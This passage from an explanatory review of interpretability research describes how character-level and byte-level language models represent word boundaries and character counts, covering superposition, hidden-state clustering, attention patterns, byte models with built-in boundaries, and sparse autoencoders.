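The next layer reads a feature by taking the dot product of the state with that feature's direction. When only feature 1 is active, the three readings are 1, −0.5 and −0.5, so the next layer can recover the features exactly by treating negative readings as zero. When features 1 and 2 are active together, their readings are only 0.5 each, and when all three are active, they cancel to give a state of zero. Superposition therefore works well for features that are rarely active at the same time.

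Word ends seem poorly suited to sharing space with other features. About one letter in five ends a word, so a general word-end feature would often interfere with the features that shared its space. A narrower feature, such as "this word ends in -ction", is rare enough to share space with little interference. We might therefore expect a network to give word ends a direction mostly separate from other features, whether or not that direction matches a single unit.

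Superposition would also explain why so many units are hard to interpret. *Concept-Guided Interpretability via Neural Chunking* (Wu, Alaniz and colleagues, 2025) cites evidence that only a small fraction of units have a single meaning and that many respond to several unrelated concepts. Kementchedjhieva and Lopez could interpret only about 40 of their 256 units. But a unit that seems uninterpretable may have a single meaning that nobody recognised from the five contexts that activated it most strongly.

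### Clusters of hidden states

If the information lies in combinations of units, researchers can compare whole hidden states. Wu and colleagues started with small recurrent networks that read artificial strings, such as the letters ABCD scattered among repeated Es. They assigned each unit's activation to a cluster and wrote each hidden state as a list of cluster numbers. A lookup table that matched these lists to letters recovered the input perfectly on test strings.

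They also swapped hidden states to see whether the predictions changed. When they put in the state for A, B or C and gave the network the next letter of the pattern, it predicted the letter after that. This is weaker evidence than it seems, because C always follows B and D always follows C in strings of this kind, so the new input letter could have produced most of the predictions without the swapped state.

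In *Interpreting Word-Level Hidden State Behaviour of Character-Level LSTM Language Models*, Hiebert, Peterson and colleagues (2018) trained a network with three LSTM layers of 512 units each on *War and Peace* in English, with the spaces left in. They recorded the top layer's hidden state after each of the first 50,000 characters and grouped similar states with HDBSCAN, an algorithm that looks for dense regions. HDBSCAN doesn't need the number of clusters to be set in advance, and it can leave a point out of every cluster.

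Hiebert and colleagues obtained 67 clusters, and word ends didn't form a single group. One cluster consisted mostly of the last letters of words, but nearly all its published examples come from words beginning with "th", such as "this", "that" and "they". The researchers found no clusters defined only by the characters that came next; each also had a pattern in the preceding characters.

This doesn't rule out a boundary direction, because clustering depends on distance across all 512 units. In the two-unit example, the states vary three times as much with topic as with word boundaries, so clustering would mostly group them by topic, while a probe can ignore the topic variation.

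Hiebert and colleagues then clustered only the states at spaces and line breaks, where the network has to predict the first letter of the next word, using the first 250,000 characters. The 70 resulting clusters reflected the word that had just ended, and often its part of speech. One cluster contained 89.9% of the modal verbs, such as "would" and "could", that were followed by a space or line break. It also contained "just", perhaps because it resembles "must". Another cluster contained possessive uses of "'s" but not uses that stood for "is", so the state reflected more than spelling.

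The part of speech of the last word helps predict the next one, since a verb often follows "would". But Hiebert and colleagues chose their published examples because they were interesting. Of all the clusters, 71% either contained only one or two different words or depended on the punctuation before the space, so most of the structure reflected particular words or punctuation rather than grammatical classes.

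Hiebert and colleagues also made a vector for each word by averaging the states at the spaces after it. "Deck" occurs once in the novel, as a verb, and its five nearest neighbours were the verbs "delve", "dwell", "descry", "deny" and "decide". The researchers attribute the shared part of speech to the context of that one use. The neighbours also all begin with "d", so the state at the end of a word seems to combine its spelling with its grammatical role.

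### Word ends in a byte-level transformer

Each layer of a transformer computes a vector at every position, and attention carries information from earlier positions to later ones. Goriely and Buttery's probes showed that such vectors can contain information about word boundaries, but a transformer could also use boundaries by gathering information about a word at one position and attending to that position later.

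In *Byte Language Models*, Wang, Luo and colleagues (2026) found signs of this in a byte-level model with about 1 billion parameters and 28 layers. Three in every four layers use Gated DeltaNet, a recurrent mechanism, and the rest use ordinary attention. They gave the model prompts in which a phrase such as "quiet birds cross ocean waves daily" appeared twice with the spaces removed, and measured its attention to the first copy while it predicted each byte of the second.

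When the model copied text, its middle layers attended to the same few positions for several bytes in a row, although the simplest way to copy would be to attend to a different source byte each time. These positions were at or near the last bytes of words, and the pattern persisted when the researchers put other separators between the words, such as "|" or "and".

This evidence consists of attention maps averaged over ten phrases. Wang and colleagues don't report what share of the attention fell on word-final bytes, so we can't tell how closely the positions match word ends. The model's input may also have made word ends stand out before the first layer processed it. At every byte, the model received learned vectors for the last five, six, seven and eight bytes as well as for the byte itself. Every word in the test phrases was five bytes long, so at the last byte of each word, the five-byte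 vector corresponded to exactly that word. Repeating the test with words of three or four letters would help rule out this explanation.

Wang and colleagues also tested whether the later layers could work with chunks instead of bytes:

1. A smaller byte-level model measured the surprisal of each byte in the prompt. A new chunk began at each of the most surprising bytes, giving about one chunk for every four bytes.
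2. The researchers averaged the large model's vectors within each chunk and ran a range of its layers on the averages only.
3. They added the resulting changes back to the original byte vectors and ran the remaining layers as usual, without any retraining.

When layers 21 to 27 processed chunks, the paper describes test performance as "close to" that of the unmodified model. Starting at a much earlier layer reduced performance more. So a quarter of the layers could process the prompt without a separate computation for each byte.

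However, this experiment doesn't test the positions that stood out in the attention maps. The chunks came from another model's surprisal, and averaging uses every byte in a chunk, not just the last. The final layer also still had access to the original byte vectors, and the bytes the model generated were never merged. The result therefore suggests that these layers mostly add information that neighbouring bytes can share, but it doesn't suggest that letter-level detail has become unnecessary.

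For comparison, the researchers did the same to a subword model, which reads tokens instead of bytes, and its performance dropped substantially for almost every layer range. But its tokens average 4.6 bytes, so merging four of them combines about 18 bytes, or several words. We would expect this to do more damage than merging four bytes. Merging bytes into chunks of the same lengths but with shifted boundaries would be a better control.

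The byte model's surprisal was as uneven as earlier studies suggested. It was below 0.1 bits for 57% of bytes and above 4 bits for 7.4%. With each token's surprisal divided evenly among its bytes, the subword model's shares were 16% and 2.4%. Averaging the byte model's surprisal within subword tokens gave almost the same distribution as the subword model's. Averaging it over fixed groups of four bytes matched less well, so the unevenness follows token boundaries to some extent.

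### Models with boundaries built in

Other byte-level models group bytes by design. *Disentangling Language Modeling and Boundaries* (Haltiuk, 2026) summarises three ways of choosing the groups. The Byte Latent Transformer uses the entropy of the next byte, while H-Net learns where to split during training. Bolmo starts from a subword model and learns to reproduce the boundaries of that model's tokenizer, the program that cuts text into tokens. Bolmo's output vocabulary contains each byte twice, once as an ordinary byte and once as the last byte of a group. Bolmo therefore predicts boundaries explicitly, somewhat like the network that Christiansen and colleagues trained to predict the ends of utterances.

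Haltiuk reports that Bolmo's boundaries barely differ from those of the original tokenizer, which suggests that boundaries are easy to learn from examples. Haltiuk also proposes that researchers could change where such a model places boundaries without changing what it knows, and vice versa, but the experiments to test this are still only planned.

Grouping makes a model faster, because most of its layers process a shorter sequence, but it seems to make the model worse at handling individual letters. In *Toppling the Hierarchy in Byte-level Language Modeling*, Edman and Fraser (2026) trained models that differed in which layers worked on every byte and which worked only at word boundaries. They then trained the models briefly on tasks such as spelling out a word or swapping two of its letters, and tested them on CUTE, a set of such tasks.

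Among the 12-layer models, the one that processed every byte throughout scored 62.6%, and those with word-level layers scored between 0.1% and 50.8%. With 24 layers and four times as much text, the byte model scored 76.6% and the others between 54.9% and 71.5%. The 12-layer models differed much less on general language tests, with averages between 37.7% and 41.2%.

Besides attention, each transformer layer has a feed-forward part, which processes each position separately. Edman and Fraser moved the two parts to the word level separately in the middle ten of 12 layers:

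| Attention in the middle layers | Feed-forward part in the middle layers | CUTE (%) | Training speed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every byte | Every byte | 62.6 | 1.00 |
| Every byte | Word level | 44.0 | 1.31 |
| Word level | Every byte | 2.6 | 1.43 |
| Word level | Word level | 0.1 | 2.17 |

Most of the loss comes from restricting attention. If a model can attend to only one position per word, that position has to contain all the spelling information that later layers need. A model without built-in groups can attend to the end of a word for its meaning and to individual bytes for its spelling.

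Wang and colleagues ran seven layers on chunks with little loss in performance, even on CUTE. Their results may differ from those above because their model had learned to process every byte before they merged any, and they merged bytes only in late layers. Among Edman and Fraser's 24-layer models with word-level layers, the best also had those layers late. In the 12-layer models, though, the same arrangement scored only 22.0%, compared with 50.8% when the word-level layers came early, so it isn't clear that byte-level processing generally matters less in late layers.

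Edman and Fraser used spaces to place the word-level positions, so their study doesn't directly measure the drawbacks of boundaries that come from entropy or training. They expect similar results in other languages written in the Latin alphabet, but caution that Chinese may differ because it has many characters and short words.

### A count held on a curve

The boundary signals described so far need only one direction each. A count is harder to store, and the hand-built letter counter's activation stopped rising after three letters. *When Models Manipulate Manifolds* (Gurnee, Ameisen and colleagues, 2025) traces how a large model keeps a count over much longer distances.

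"When Models Manipulate Manifolds" examines how Claude 3.5 Haiku, an Anthropic model, predicts line breaks in text with a fixed line width. The model has to count the characters since the last line break, compare that count with the width of earlier lines, and determine whether the next word will fit. Because it reads tokens rather than characters, it has to learn the length of each token and add the lengths up. A character-level model would only need to add one to the count at each step.

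Gurnee and colleagues averaged the model's activations for each count from 1 to 150. The averages formed a twisting curve rather than a straight line, even though a linear probe predicted the count very well from the activations ($R^2 = 0.985$). Six dimensions captured 95% of the variance among the averages. Ten features covered the curve, each active over its own range of counts, such as 35 to 55, with two or three active at a time.

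To see why a curve is useful, suppose that the model places each count $i$ on a circle at an angle $i\omega$, and each line width $k$ at an angle $k\omega$. Attention compares vectors by their dot product. If an attention head first rotates the count by $\varepsilon\omega$, the dot product is

$$\cos\big((k - i - \varepsilon)\,\omega\big),$$

which is largest when exactly $\varepsilon$ characters remain on the line. As long as the counts cover less than a full circle, the same head works for every line width. If the model stored both numbers along a single direction, the dot product would be proportional to $i \times k$, which just grows with both and has no peak near the end of the line. Gurnee and colleagues found heads that perform this kind of rotation with different offsets, and the model combines them to estimate how much room is left. (The spiral code in the network that repeats words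 also involves rotation, though it stores the order of phonemes.)

Five attention heads in the first layer produce the curve together. Each adds something close to a straight line, and their sum is curved. The sum predicts the count with an $R^2$ of 0.93, and using eleven heads from the first two layers raises the $R^2$ to 0.97.

The researchers also tested whether the model uses the curve. Erasing the subspace that contains it had a large effect on the loss only where the next token was a line break. In one prompt, the line was 42 characters long, and adding the next word, "aluminum", would have pushed it past the 50-character limit. Replacing the average activation for 42 characters with the average for another count changed whether the model broke the line.

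Erasing a subspace can also delete unrelated features that share it through superposition. Gurnee and colleagues argue that this is less of a concern for the count because it is active almost everywhere, which makes it harder for other features to share its space. The same argument applies, less strongly, to a signal for word ends. But the tokenizer in their study had already divided the text into pieces that often match words, so the study isn't evidence about how models find words.

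### Looking for directions without labels

Gurnee and colleagues found the ten features with a relative of the sparse autoencoder, a network that learns to reconstruct a model's activations from a large set of features. As *Position* (2025), an argument for using the method to discover unknown concepts, explains, the set can be larger than the number of units, but only a few features may be active at once. In a simple version, the autoencoder turns a hidden state $h$ into feature activations $z$, and these back into an estimate $\hat h$ of the state:

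$$z = \max(0,\ W_e h + c), \qquad \hat h = W_d z$$

Training minimises $\lVert h - \hat h\rVert^2 + \lambda \sum_j |z_j|$, where $\lambda$ sets the penalty on active features. The method needs no labels, so it could in principle find a boundary direction that nobody had thought to look for. *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models* (2023) reports that the features learned this way were easier to interpret than those from comparable methods.

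There is no well-known study of this kind on a character-level or byte-level language model. A sparse autoencoder also might not find a general boundary feature even if there were one. Suppose the state at the end of "action" is the sum of a "word end" vector and an "-ion" vector, each of length 1 and at right angles to the other. Representing them as two features, each with an activation of 1, gives a sparsity penalty of $2\lambda$. A single feature that points halfway between them, with an activation of $\sqrt2$, reconstructs the same state with a penalty of only $1.41\lambda$.

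The penalty therefore favours many specific features, such as "end of a word in -ion", over one feature for all word ends, if the autoencoder has enough features. Gurnee and colleagues describe a similar problem with the line-break features, which divide one curve into ten pieces that researchers have to put back together. For a character-level model, researchers could check for this splitting by fitting a probe for word ends and counting how many of the autoencoder's features have a large component along the probe's direction.
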